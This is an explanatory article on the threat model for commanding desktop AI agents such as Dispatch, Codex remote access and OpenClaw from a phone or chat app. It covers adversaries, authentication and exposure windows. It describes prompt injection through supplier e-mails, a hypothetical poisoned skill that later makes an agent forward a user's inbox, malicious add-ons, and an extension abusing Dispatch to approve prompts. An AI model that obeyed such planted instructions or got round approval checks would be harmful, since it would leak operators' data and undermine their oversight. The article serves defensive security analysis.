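# Commanding a desktop AI agent from a distance: the threat model and oversight when the operator is away

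## How does a person command a desktop agent from a distance?

A desktop agent is an AI system that works on a person's own computer. It reads and changes files, starts programs, runs commands and uses websites through the person's browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for the person to act on, it takes the action itself. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, describes a user who states an outcome and returns later to finished documents and sorted files.

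In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made it possible to command a desktop agent without being at the computer. A person can now send a message from a phone to start the agent working on an unattended machine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install and run themselves, takes orders through ordinary chat apps.

The operator is the person on whose behalf the agent acts and who has the right to command it. The host is the computer on which the agent acts. The command path is everything an order passes through between the sender and the action on the host. That path can contain a lot even for an everyday order, such as when an operator on a train asks her computer at home to gather the month's invoices from her e-mail, fill in a spreadsheet and send it to her accountant.

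### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so a separate program has to turn that text into actions. The program gives the model the order and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for searching the mailbox, opening a file, running a command or taking a screenshot. The model then writes either an answer or a request to use one of the tools. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

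For the invoices, the first tool call might be a mailbox search. Suppose it returns fourteen messages. The agent opens each one, looks for the date and the amount, finds that two messages concern the same bill, and has to decide whether the spreadsheet gets one row or two. One sentence from the operator has led to several dozen tool calls, none of which she chose. The model also reads her instruction and her suppliers' e-mails together as one continuous text.

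Vendors often call such an agent "local", but the word can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the local form of Cowork runs the agent loop on the user's device. The model still runs on Anthropic's servers, so the passages the agent reads from a file at home are sent there for processing.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured description of how someone could harm or misuse a system. It lists the assets worth protecting, the adversaries who might want them, the entry points they could use, and the trust boundaries where the system must check data or commands before relying on them.

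In the invoice example, the assets include the bank details on the invoices, the rest of the mailbox, every web site where the browser is still logged in, and the power to send mail in the operator's name. Possible adversaries include a thief with her unlocked phone and a fraudulent supplier. Either could get in through something she uses every day, such as the phone, her account with the vendor, a chat app, or an e-mail that the agent opens. There is a trust boundary where the desktop app accepts a message from outside, and a less visible one where the model reads an e-mail, because the agent should use a stranger's text as information but not follow instructions in it. The agent can also damage the same assets without any adversary, for example by sending the accountant the wrong file.

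### One order through Dispatch

Dispatch is the part of Cowork that takes instructions from a phone. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026. Within a week, Anthropic announced in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) that instructions from the phone could also make Claude point, click and navigate on the screen at home. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* describes Dispatch as the user sees it. Pluto Security, a firm, reconstructed the inner workings of the macOS version in March 2026 from log files, the app's code and a disk image. Its account is one firm's interpretation of one build, and Anthropic has changed the product since.

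Before leaving home, the operator pairs her phone with the desktop app. Pairing is the one-time step that links a device or chat account to the agent. She also gives Claude access to her files and sets the computer to stay awake, since Dispatch works only while the computer is awake and the Claude Desktop app is open.

On the train she types her order into the Dispatch tab of the Claude app. The phone sends it to Anthropic's servers, which serve as the relay between phone and host. The desktop app at home receives the order over a streaming connection, and a component called the sessions bridge passes it to a parent agent, a session that persists from one task to the next. Anthropic gives each user one continuous thread that never resets, so the parent agent can draw on last month's invoice run and the operator doesn't have to explain which accountant she means.

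The parent agent identifies the type of task and starts a child agent to do it, sending programming to Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and office work to Cowork. According to Pluto Security, a child cannot start other children or read the transcripts of other sessions, which limits how far one child's mistake can spread.

The child now runs the loop. It can reach the mail through the browser or through a connector, which is a link to an online service that the operator set up earlier. For the spreadsheet it needs a folder. When it requests one, the app sends a permission prompt to the phone, asking the operator to allow or refuse that one action, and the order may stall until the operator answers. Pluto counted five such requests in a single session. Once the operator agrees, the app makes the folder available inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent's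 code from the rest of the host. If the job calls for Excel itself, the child can turn to computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard on the real desktop, outside the virtual machine. In the version that Pluto examined, the browser also acted outside the virtual machine and had access to the operator's own logged-in sessions.

Pluto describes the Cowork agent as running inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the agent loop runs outside it, as do web fetches and the reading and writing of files in connected folders, and that only shell commands and the code Claude writes run inside. Anthropic's description deserves more weight, because Anthropic knows its own design and may have changed it after March.

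Once the spreadsheet has gone to the accountant, the result returns by the same route as the order. The parent checks the child's transcript from time to time and reports through Anthropic's servers to the phone, where a notification appears. Dispatch delivers the outcome without the individual steps, so the operator has to open the child's session for details. Pluto several times found the phone view apparently stuck while the agent at home was busy, and thought this might be a symptom of a new feature.

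### Other routes to the host

Anthropic launched Remote Control, a feature of Claude Code, in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices*). The operator starts a session on the host computer and can later open it from a phone or browser. According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, the host registers with Anthropic's servers and polls them for work, so it makes only outgoing requests and never has to accept a connection from outside. The terminal, browser and phone show the same conversation, and the operator can type into any of them. The session survives a laptop going to sleep, but it ends if someone closes the terminal or if the machine is awake without a network for roughly ten minutes.

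The operator can also reach an open Claude Code session through a channel, which is a chat app or other message source outside Anthropic's apps that she connects to the agent. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* lists Telegram, Discord and iMessage. With Telegram, the operator creates a bot, and a plugin on the host keeps checking that bot for new messages. Her order about the invoices goes to Telegram's servers, and the plugin collects it and passes the text to the session. A sender allowlist, the list of identities whose messages the agent accepts as orders, is supposed to keep strangers out, but the chat company is still part of the command path. The terminal at home shows the incoming message and a confirmation such as "sent", but the reply itself appears only in the chat, so the record of the exchange is split between the two. An error tracker or an automated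 test system can also push an event into the session, and the agent reacts to it.

OpenAI built remote access to Codex, its programming agent, around its own relay. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the operator uses her phone to scan a QR code on the host's screen, then confirms that both devices use the same ChatGPT account. Files, credentials, plugins and browser sessions remain on the host. The phone receives screenshots, terminal output, test results, approval requests and diffs, which show a file's text before and after a change. This is far more than a Dispatch user gets, and according to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), the updates arrive in real time. On a Windows host, computer use requires an unlocked session in the foreground, so an absent operator leaves her desktop open to anyone in the room.

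It is less certain how much OpenAI's relay can read. *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes encrypted messages that reveal only metadata to the relay, such as session and device identifiers, but this is one developer's account. OpenAI calls the relay "secure" in both documents without being that specific, and says in its May announcement that the relay also keeps session state and context in sync. Vaughan's companion article, *Codex Remote GA*, asserts that source code never leaves the host, yet it lists diffs, which contain source code, among the things that cross the relay.

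OpenClaw does not use a vendor's relay. Messages go to the Gateway, an always-on process on the operator's own host that also runs the agent. On a regular installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway listens only on the loopback address, which other computers cannot reach, but container images (ready-packed installations) listen on an exposed address. Because there is no vendor's relay, the operator has to manage the Gateway's network settings herself. Orders arrive through the chat services she connects, and most of these channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send to other conversations and other chat services, so an order that came in by Telegram may produce a message on WhatsApp.

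The table compares the five designs. Dates in the last column show when the stated availability held.

| System | Where the work runs | What carries the order | What the operator sees meanwhile | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | On the host, with Claude Desktop open | Claude phone app, Anthropic's servers, desktop app | Permission prompts, then the outcome; steps only if she opens the session | Limited beta, closed to new users (November 2026) |
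| Remote Control | On the host, in an open Claude Code session | Claude app or browser, Anthropic's servers | The same conversation as on the host | Research preview on all plans; organisations must switch it on (May 2026) |
| Channels | On the host, in an open Claude Code session | Chat app or automated source, then a plugin on the host | Replies in the chat | Research preview (November 2026) |
| Codex remote access | On the host, or on a machine that the host reaches over SSH, an encrypted login | ChatGPT phone app or another computer, OpenAI's relay | Screenshots, terminal output, diffs, test results, permission prompts | General release (since June 2026) |
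| OpenClaw | On the host, under the Gateway | Chat app, then the Gateway | Replies in the chat | Open source, for users to install (November 2026) |

Remote access to Codex went from preview to general release in about six weeks. OpenAI previewed it for Mac hosts on 14 May 2026, extended it to Windows later that month, as 9to5Mac reported in *ChatGPT for iOS and Android can now start Codex work on Windows*, and made it generally available on 25 June. Vaughan says the general release covers only paid plans, but Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), which relays OpenAI's release notes, lists all ChatGPT plans. The release notes are the better guide, and the May preview had already included free accounts. In July OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, as MacRumors reported in *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). By late August OpenAI was calling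 the feature Remote in *Working on your phone*.

Dispatch was generally available to Pro and Max subscribers in August 2026, but by November Anthropic had closed it to new users and was directing them to Cowork in the cloud.

### Cloud agents and remote desktop software

A cloud agent runs on the vendor's servers, in a temporary environment separate from the operator's computer. Cowork gained a cloud version in July 2026, and TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* noted that Anthropic still supported local sessions. On 6 October, Anthropic moved all new Cowork tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to the cloud, and its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* describes no way to switch back. In late November, Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still described a switch between cloud and local execution, though not for users of the merged chat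 and Cowork interface. Organisations can still run tasks locally in existing desktop deployments. Individuals who want new tasks to run on their own computer have to use Claude Code.

Even after the move, a cloud session can use the operator's folders, browser and screen through the Claude Desktop app, provided that the app is open. The loop then runs at Anthropic but acts on her computer, so for that time the session is effectively a desktop agent as far as her files are concerned.

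According to Anthropic, a cloud session can reach local folders only if the operator started it on the desktop or set it up as a scheduled task. If she started the session on the train, the agent could collect the invoices through an e-mail connector but could not open the spreadsheet at home. If she started it at her desk, she could steer it from her phone and the agent could open the spreadsheet too. If the desktop app closes, the session continues without the local files.

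Remote desktop software is much older than desktop agents and leaves the work with the person. It sends the traveller a picture of the host's screen and sends back her clicks and keystrokes. She would open each invoice herself, type each amount and press "send". Anyone who controls the connection has wide power over the host, so its security matters just as much as with an agent. But the software takes no actions of its own, and the operator sees the screen she is acting on. An agent keeps working from her one-sentence instruction even when her train enters a tunnel and she loses the connection.

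### Steering, delegating and scheduling

An operator who steers follows a live session and corrects the agent as it works. She sees the fourteen invoices, spots the duplicate and tells the agent to drop it. If she delegates, she states the outcome, puts the phone away and learns about the duplicate after the accountant has the file. If she schedules the task, she gives the order once, for the last day of every month, and the agent applies an instruction from October to e-mails that arrive in December, when she may have forgotten it. Scheduled Cowork tasks have run in the cloud since the October change and need no device online.

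In its comparison, Anthropic recommends Remote Control for steering, Dispatch for delegating, and scheduled tasks for recurring work. Codex supports both steering and delegating, since the operator can follow existing threads and start new ones from a phone. With Channels, an event can start work without an order from the operator at that moment.

These uses depend on the operator's attention at least as much as on the product. An operator who opens a Remote Control session and then falls asleep on the train has delegated the invoices, even if she meant to supervise the work. Remote Control puts the whole conversation on her phone, but once she stops watching, she relies on notifications. Claude decides when to send them, typically when a long task finishes or when it needs a decision from her. She can turn notifications on or off, or request one in her instructions, but she cannot otherwise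 choose which events reach her.

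## What changes in the threat model when the operator leaves the desk?

Suppose the operator gives the agent the invoice instruction from her desk on Monday and from the train on Tuesday. The wording, the model, the mailbox and the agent's permissions are the same on both days, so whatever makes Tuesday riskier must come from her absence.

### The same order at the desk and from the train

An operator at her desk types orders directly into the computer that will carry them out. When she is away, her orders pass through her phone, her account and a relay or chat service, and someone else could insert an order at any of these points. Anthropic warns Dispatch users about this chain and advises them to turn the feature on only if they trust every app and service in it. The host's logs may be of little help in tracing an inserted order afterwards. In the version of Dispatch that Pluto Security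 examined, the logs did not show whether a message came from the phone or the desktop, so the operator could not use them to distinguish an order she typed at her desk from one a thief sent from her phone.

A paired phone or connected chat account can still command the agent after the operator returns to her desk. Her presence only gives her a better chance of noticing a command she did not give.

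The state of the computer changes too. A home computer is usually asleep or locked when its owner is out, and a message from outside will not make it start working. To use Dispatch, the owner has to leave it awake, and the browser may still be logged in to her accounts. Anyone who enters the room, or any malicious program already on the machine, has more time to act without the owner there.

The operator also has less context for each decision when she is away. If the agent requests a folder while she is at her desk, she can see which e-mail it has just opened and check the folder herself. Pluto found that on the train she sees the folder's name but may not understand what the agent will do with it. Some permissions are also broad. In the version Pluto examined, a Dispatch agent's permission for computer use lasted 30 minutes, long enough for many clicks that she would never see.

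When she is away, she also learns of trouble later. On Monday she might notice files disappearing from a window, but on Tuesday she depends on what reaches her phone. Pluto noted that the child agent can take many steps before the parent agent checks on it. Software could watch in her place, but *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists OpenClaw's inability to detect unusual behaviour at run time as a gap. To stop the agent, she then needs her phone, a connection and a host that responds, whereas at home she could close the program or pull the plug.

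The agent's permissions, such as the ability to empty a folder, stay the same when the operator leaves her desk. According to Anthropic, Dispatch uses the connectors, plugins and file access that she has already set up for Cowork. Her absence also doesn't make the model easier to deceive. If a supplier's e-mail contains a planted instruction, the same model receives the same text wherever she is, so her location doesn't affect whether it follows the instruction.

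Being at the desk doesn't always give the operator more control. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default for a single trusted operator in September 2026 let the agent run commands on the host without a permission prompt. An operator who keeps that default gets no more prompts at her desk than she does away from it. Her only extra protection at the desk is that she can watch the screen, and she loses that whenever she steps away.

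### Who could cause harm

The table lists who or what could cause harm through the agent. Its last column shows what the operator's absence contributes, including the remote access she sets up because she is away.

| Adversary | Entry point | Capability needed | Goal | What absence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who can send messages | A connected chat app or a reachable Gateway | An account on the same service and a way past pairing or the sender allowlist | Give orders, obtain data | A way in |
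| Author of content the agent reads | E-mail, web page or document | Text placed where the agent will open it | Redirect the task, send data out | Time before anyone notices |
| Thief of the phone or account | The paired phone or the vendor account | An unlocked phone, or the login | Anything the operator could order | A way in |
| Another member of a shared chat | A group that includes the agent | Ordinary membership | Borrow the operator's authority, plant instructions for later | A way in |
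| Supplier of add-ons | A skill or plugin | An add-on that the operator installs | Steal credentials, keep lasting access | Time before anyone notices |
| The relay's owner or an intruder there | The servers between phone and host | Control of those servers, and messages they can read or forge | Read results, insert orders | A way in |
| Malware on the host | Local files or a browser extension | Code that already runs on the host | Act through the agent, answer its permission prompts | Remote features to abuse, and nobody at the screen |
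| The agent itself when it errs | Any tool it can use | Its ordinary permissions | None | Time before anyone notices |

A stranger may need little skill to misuse the agent. According to OpenClaw, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Pairing and sender allowlists are meant to keep strangers out, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 35 security advisories against OpenClaw's links to chat services. Of these, 13 concerned allowlists that relied on identity details a sender could change.

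A member of a shared chat doesn't have to get past these checks if the operator has already allowed the group. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that people may put an agent designed for one trusted operator into a group, where it processes text from everyone. OpenClaw's position is that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the operator gave it, and it does not support a shared Gateway for people who distrust each other. In September 2026, an agent outside a sandbox could by default also read the transcripts of every other session on its Gateway, so a group member might be able to use it to access the operator's private conversations.

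OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, come from many suppliers. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that ClawHub, the marketplace for skills, offered more than 56,000 of them. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a community draft, rated the remaining risk from malicious skills as critical because skills ran without a sandbox and had little review.

Whether malware on the host has any use for the agent depends on how much access it starts with. Malware that can already read the operator's files may not need the agent. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes research showing that an extension could abuse Dispatch to approve prompts and execute code through Claude Desktop. An extension normally works inside the browser, so the agent would let it reach the rest of the computer.

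Official advice already treats the agent's own errors together with attacks. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports on a joint advisory that three Singapore government bodies issued on 6 November 2026. They warned that personal agents may make mistakes, that outsiders may trick them through messages or websites, and that some keep working in the background when nobody is actively using them.

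### How the OpenClaw papers model the adversary

Several papers from 2026 contain adversary models for OpenClaw. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model closest to the table above, and describes adversaries by identity, capability and objective. They include the sender of malicious messages, the author of content, the developer of a harmful skill, another user of a shared installation, and someone who impersonates a device to connect to the Gateway.

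Their list leaves out the relay owner, which makes sense for a system without a vendor's relay, although the chat companies that carry the messages are in a similar position. It also leaves out a thief who has the operator's real phone, which, unlike an impostor's device, has already passed the device check.

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by access instead. A remote attacker can only plant text where the agent will read it, a local attacker has an ordinary user's access to the same machine, and a sophisticated attacker combines the two. They leave out physical access, flaws in the agent's software and attacks on the model provider. Those limits are reasonable for their experiments, which tested whether the agent would carry out dangerous tool calls. Applying the same limits to Dispatch would leave out much of the threat, because Anthropic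 provides both the model and the relay, and someone who picks up the unlocked phone can command the host.

In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) focus on the "untrusted-but-admitted" attacker. This is someone, such as a group member, an e-mail sender or the publisher of a skill, whose text reaches the agent through a route the operator opened. They too exclude physical access and collusion by the model provider, and they assume the attacker cannot get around pairing.

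Maloyan and Namiot are mainly concerned with harm that occurs long after the attacker has gone. In their fictional example, a member of a Telegram group asks Alice's agent on a Monday to install a skill for morning news, and the skill works. Three weeks later Alice requests a tax summary, and the agent also forwards the last fifty messages in her inbox to an address she has never seen. Alice could have watched every step on that Monday and found nothing wrong. They traced a related attack, which uses a scheduled job, through OpenClaw's code, but they leave measuring success rates to a later study.

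Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, describe the attacker with numbers. Their threat model gives each attacker five values between 0 and 1:

*A* = (*N*, *P*, *S*, *L*, *C*)

The five values measure an attacker's network access, ability to manipulate prompts, influence over skills, privileges on the host, and ability to obtain credentials. If one attacker can exploit a weakness, so can any attacker who is at least as strong on all five. A phone thief would score high on credentials and might score close to zero on the rest.

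Jamshidi and colleagues also combine the values into one weighted score. In their tests, the score accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in an index of failures at trust boundaries. It correlated only weakly with how much extra authority the agent gained (0.235, from nine data points). The operator also can't choose defences from the score alone, because a phone thief and a skill developer could have equal scores but call for different defences.

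Other threat models start from the system. Huang's has seven layers, from the language model up to the plugins around it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) uses three: cognition, execution and interaction. The OpenClaw community draft follows the stages of an attack. These models help a developer find the part that needs repair, but an operator who has lost her phone would have to search every layer to learn what whoever finds it can do.

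These threat models mostly leave out errors that involve no attacker. The community draft declares nothing out of scope, yet it has no entry for a mistake the agent makes on its own. Jin and colleagues come closer to covering such errors when they list "silent breakage from refactoring" among their attack scenarios, since a developer can accidentally break a skill while tidying its code.

None of these adversary models includes the operator's distance from the host as a variable. Shan and colleagues' defence requires human approval for high-risk actions, which works as intended only if someone is there to answer and can judge what the agent is about to do.

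### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until someone or something stops it. It consists of the time to detect the harm and the time to stop it. A rough estimate of the loss from one incident is:

*loss* ≈ *r* × (*d* + *s*) + *h*

Here *r* is the rate at which harm accumulates, *d* is the time to detect it, *s* is the time to stop it, and *h* is the harm already complete at the first action. The examples below use invented numbers to show how the formula behaves.

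Suppose the operator asks the agent to remove duplicate photographs, and the agent starts deleting the originals at two files per second. If she is at her desk, she notices after 20 seconds and takes another 5 seconds to stop it, so she loses 2 × (20 + 5) = 50 files. If she is on a train, she notices after 40 minutes and needs another 2 minutes to reach the agent and stop it, so she loses 2 × (2,400 + 120) = 5,040 files, about a hundred times as many.

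On the train, noticing the problem earlier would help her much more than a faster stop button. Noticing after 20 minutes instead of 40 would save 2,400 files, while stopping the agent in 5 seconds instead of 2 minutes would save 230.

The formula holds only while there is something left to destroy. If the folder holds only 3,000 photographs, the agent empties it in 25 minutes, and a warning after 40 minutes saves none of them. With a good backup, she loses mainly the time she spends restoring files.

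Now suppose the agent sends the invoice spreadsheet, bank details included, to the wrong address. The harm in this case does not accumulate over time, so *r* is zero and *h* is the whole loss. The stranger has the spreadsheet whether the operator notices after 20 seconds or 40 minutes, though noticing sooner lets her warn her suppliers sooner. To prevent the loss, something has to stop the message before it is sent.

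A short delay can give the operator time to stop an e-mail. If her mail service holds each message for 30 seconds, she can cancel it from her desk, where she needs 25 seconds to notice and act. On the train, she would still be far too late.

Many real incidents combine the two kinds of harm. If the agent sends the spreadsheet to all fourteen suppliers at one message a minute, nobody can recall the first message, but someone can still prevent the others. An operator at the desk would stop the agent after the first message, but if the operator is on the train, all fourteen suppliers receive the file.

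Absence therefore increases *d* and *s*. It does not directly affect *r* or *h*, which depend on what the agent may do and how fast it works. The operator can reduce *r* and *h* before she leaves by giving the agent fewer permissions. The formula covers only one incident, and the new command path may make incidents more frequent. Her expected loss over a year is roughly the number of incidents times the average loss from each.

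The 40 minutes in the example may be optimistic. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) examines an always-on agent that ran commands with nothing to intercept them. A second agent was meant to oversee it, but became active only when the lead researcher opened a session, and messages between the two agents took hours to a day. This was one research group's arrangement, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary Dispatch user would notice a problem.

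Jamshidi and colleagues also include a measure of duration, persistence, which is the expected time a weakness stays open to exploitation before someone fixes it. This differs from the exposure window, since a weakness can stay open for months without causing any loss, while a deletion run may be over in a minute. In the example of Alice's inbox, the weakness enters with the news skill, but the exposure window begins three weeks later, when the agent starts to forward her messages.

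### Are these just the risks of remote access?

A security engineer could reasonably object that very little of this is new. People have used remote desktop programs and SSH for decades, often on machines that stay on with nobody nearby, and anyone who steals the login can do whatever the owner can. Administrators also run scripts overnight that change thousands of files, and a faulty script can run until morning. On this view, a desktop agent is a remote access tool that takes commands in ordinary language, so the usual defences of strong logins, few openings to the internet and quick security updates should be enough.

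OpenClaw's own documentation partly supports the objection. It describes remote execution on a paired device as a capability the operator intends to have, not as a vulnerability in itself.

From the host, a desktop AI agent can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary remote control program. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (2026) examines a Windows program that calls itself "Remote AI Agent". It takes screenshots, clicks, types and runs commands on instructions from a relay, as an ordinary remote control program could. Claude, which wrote the analysis, inferred from the program's name and design that its makers built it for an AI model. Nobody observed who or what sent it commands, so the case is only an illustration.

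Much of the command path can be defended in the same ways as a remote desktop, because a phone thief, an intruder at the relay and a stranger who gets past pairing all resemble people who break into one. But a remote desktop passes on keystrokes, while an agent receives a goal. Shan and colleagues make the same contrast between older programming tools, which needed explicit commands, and agents, which interpret what the user wants and carry out a sequence of operations by themselves.

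Knowing who sent an order is less informative when the order goes to an agent. A delete command typed over SSH specifies exactly what to delete. When the operator tells an agent to tidy a folder, the agent decides which files to delete, and it can choose the wrong ones even if the order is genuine and the login is secure.

Using an agent also lets people influence the work without tampering with the connection. A fraudulent e-mail has to deceive the model, rather than the traveller who would read it on a remote desktop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats the line between the user's request and such content as a trust boundary, which remote desktop software doesn't need there.

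Overnight scripts are a better comparison than remote desktops because they also run without supervision, but a script's author fixes the steps in advance. She can read the script, test it on a copy of the folder and expect the same steps at night. A well-written script also copies a supplier's sentence into a spreadsheet cell without executing it as an instruction. An agent chooses its next step after reading the e-mail, so its operator cannot review all the steps before she leaves.

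A thief probably benefits from this as well. A thief with a stolen remote desktop login has to search an unfamiliar computer for the bank details, while one with a stolen phone that commands an agent could ask the agent to find them. In Dispatch, the agent also has the context of the operator's earlier tasks.

An operator who protects her agent as carefully as she would a remote desktop is therefore protected against many of the adversaries in the table. She still has no protection against deceptive e-mails or the agent's own mistakes, because neither requires her login.

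## Who is allowed to give orders, and how does the agent recognise them?

Suppose the agent on a home computer receives a message with an instruction to send the invoice spreadsheet to the accountant. Whether the agent should obey depends on authentication, authorisation and intent. Authentication checks who sent the message. Authorisation determines what that sender may order. Intent is whether the sender meant the particular action the agent is about to take.

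A message can pass one of these checks and fail another. A thief who types on the operator's phone gets past authentication. The accountant, writing from his own account, is who he claims to be, but he may be entitled to the spreadsheet but not the rest of the mailbox. The operator passes both checks when she writes "clear out the old invoices", but the agent may still delete tax records she meant to keep.

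The table shows what each product does about the three questions, according to documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenClaw.

| Product | Whom it accepts as a sender | What an accepted sender can use | What checks intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch (October 2026) | Whoever uses the operator's Claude app | The files, connectors, plugins and apps set up for Cowork | Permission prompts for some actions |
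| Remote Control (May 2026) | Whoever is signed in to the operator's Claude account | The files and tools of the open session | Permission prompts |
| Channels (November 2026) | A chat account on the sender allowlist | The files and tools of the open session | Permission prompts, unless the operator has turned most of them off |
| Codex (May 2026) | A connected device on the same ChatGPT account and workspace | The host's projects, files, plugins and logged-in websites | Approval requests |
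| OpenClaw (September 2026) | A paired or allowlisted chat account, or a program with a Gateway credential | Whatever the agent's tools can reach | By default, no prompt before commands on the host |

All five products focus mostly on authentication. Once they accept a sender, they give that sender broad access, and if they check intent at all, they do so by asking a person.

### Accounts, codes and tokens

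Remote Control requires a full login to the operator's Claude account. An API key, the password-like string that programs use, will not start a session, and neither will the long-lived tokens that Claude Code issues for querying the model. Someone who finds such a token in an old script cannot use it to command the host. The connection uses several short-lived credentials, each for a single purpose, which limits what a thief could do with any one of them. The host still depends on Anthropic to verify who is sending the commands.

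Whoever pairs a phone with the host needs access to the account and a view of the host's screen, where Codex shows a QR code. The operator then completes any multi-factor login (a second proof besides the password), company sign-on or passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password) that her account or workspace requires. In May 2026 these requirements depended on the account or workspace, so the protection varied between users. Another computer signed in to the Codex app could add the host through its own settings, and OpenAI described no QR code for that route.

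Chat apps need a different method, because a Telegram or Discord account has no connection to the operator's account with the AI vendor. With Claude Code's channels, the operator sends any message to her bot and receives a pairing code. She approves it in the Claude Code session on the host, and the plugin adds her chat ID to the sender allowlist. A stranger could message the same bot, but a code has no effect until someone at the host approves it. Anthropic then tells the operator to restrict access to her own account. Once she does, the plugin silently drops everyone else's messages.

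The iMessage plugin skips pairing for the operator. It finds her addresses in the computer's message database and accepts whatever she texts to herself. She has to add anyone else by hand.

OpenClaw offers pairing and allowlists for chat messages too, along with an "open" setting that admits anyone. Programs that connect directly to the Gateway instead present a credential, such as a password or a gateway token, which is a long random string whose possession is the only proof. In September 2026, a program on the host could use the Gateway's control functions with the shared token and without identifying its device, while connections from the network still had to go through pairing. So a copied token was especially useful to malware already on the machine.

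The Gateway can also run commands on other paired devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes. By default, it can approve a new node without asking the operator, but only after logging in to the device over SSH and finding the exact key that the node presented. This is stronger evidence than a familiar network address, because the key must be stored under the operator's account on a machine she controls.

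### Checking the sender, not the room

Each message from a chat app carries one ID for its sender and another for the conversation. In a group these differ, and a plugin that checks the conversation's ID instead of the sender's will accept commands from every member of an approved group. If the operator adds her agent to a family group of five, all five can command her computer, and so can anyone who joins later. Anthropic's *Channels reference* therefore tells developers to compare the sender's ID with the allowlist before any text reaches Claude.

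A display name can't replace that ID because the sender can usually change it. OpenClaw has settings that match people by name on Discord, Slack and several other services, but labels them dangerous and advises against them in normal use. The sample program in Anthropic's reference deliberately has the same weakness. It identifies senders by a name they write into the request themselves, which is tolerable only because the program accepts no connections from other computers. Anthropic notes that a real chat bridge would check the user ID from the platform.

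Even a correct allowlist controls only who can set the agent to work. In May 2026 OpenClaw by default passed quoted replies and earlier messages in a thread to the model, including text from people not on the allowlist. If the operator quoted a stranger's message and asked the agent to deal with it, the stranger's words reached the model along with her order. She could change a setting to filter out such text.

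### OpenClaw's shared authority

OpenClaw's rule is that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority, because the tools give the same access whoever makes the request. For example, the agent's browser stays logged in to the operator's mailbox. OpenClaw can give each sender a separate session, so that the operator's accountant doesn't see her conversation, but both sessions may use the same tools on the same host. If she lets him message the agent to request spreadsheets, he can also ask it for her private mail. Unless she has restricted the agent's tools, the only safeguard is the model's judgement.

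A session key tells the Gateway which conversation a message belongs to, but it doesn't prove that the sender is allowed to give orders. OpenClaw calls the key "a routing selector, not an authorization token" and rejects vulnerability reports that assume otherwise. If a developer gave each member of a household a secret session key, the keys would separate their conversations but would not stop one member from reaching another's data.

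In September 2026 OpenClaw also had named roles that limited what each teammate's connection could do. It described them as guardrails for people who work together. For people who might attack each other, it still advised separate Gateways, preferably on separate computers or system accounts. Under OpenClaw's guidance from May, a team whose members trust one another can share an agent on a dedicated machine with no personal accounts logged in.

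The rule is clear and accurately reflects what the software can enforce. Under it, adding someone to a chat is roughly like giving them a login to the computer. Few people think of a group invitation that way, so the rule is easy to break by accident.

### Does Dispatch recognise the phone?

Pluto Security found in March 2026 that Dispatch required no authentication beyond the operator's Claude session. It had no multi-factor check for remote orders, no check that anyone was present at the desktop, and no device binding, which would let only one registered phone command the host. A criminal who signed in to the operator's account could therefore command the host from another phone without having to register it first.

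Because the host's logs did not separate phone messages from desktop messages, Pluto also concluded that the system cannot tell who sent a command. The evidence supports this only for the host, where Pluto examined the software and logs. The phone sends its messages to Anthropic's servers, which may record details that never reach the desktop.

It is uncertain whether the findings still hold. Anthropic's setup steps for existing Dispatch users in late October 2026 include no code to scan or compare and no registration of a particular phone, although Anthropic calls the process pairing. Its August instructions were the same. This fits Pluto's account but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic could have added a security check without mentioning it on a help page. Someone would need to examine the current app to find out.

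### Who else can command the agent?

Someone in the operator's household may need no technical skill to give the agent orders. Dispatch only works while the computer is awake and the app is open, so a flatmate who finds the screen unlocked can type the next message in the operator's thread.

Colleagues can give an agent orders through shared chat. OpenClaw warns that if a whole Slack workspace can message its agent, any member can induce the agent to use its tools. One person's request may also change files or devices that the others depend on.

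Employers' administrators mostly decide which routes exist. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator has to enable Remote Control, and the IT department can block it on a single computer. Channels stay off on these plans until an organisation owner allows them, and administrators can choose which plugins may run. These checks don't apply to individual subscribers without an organisation.

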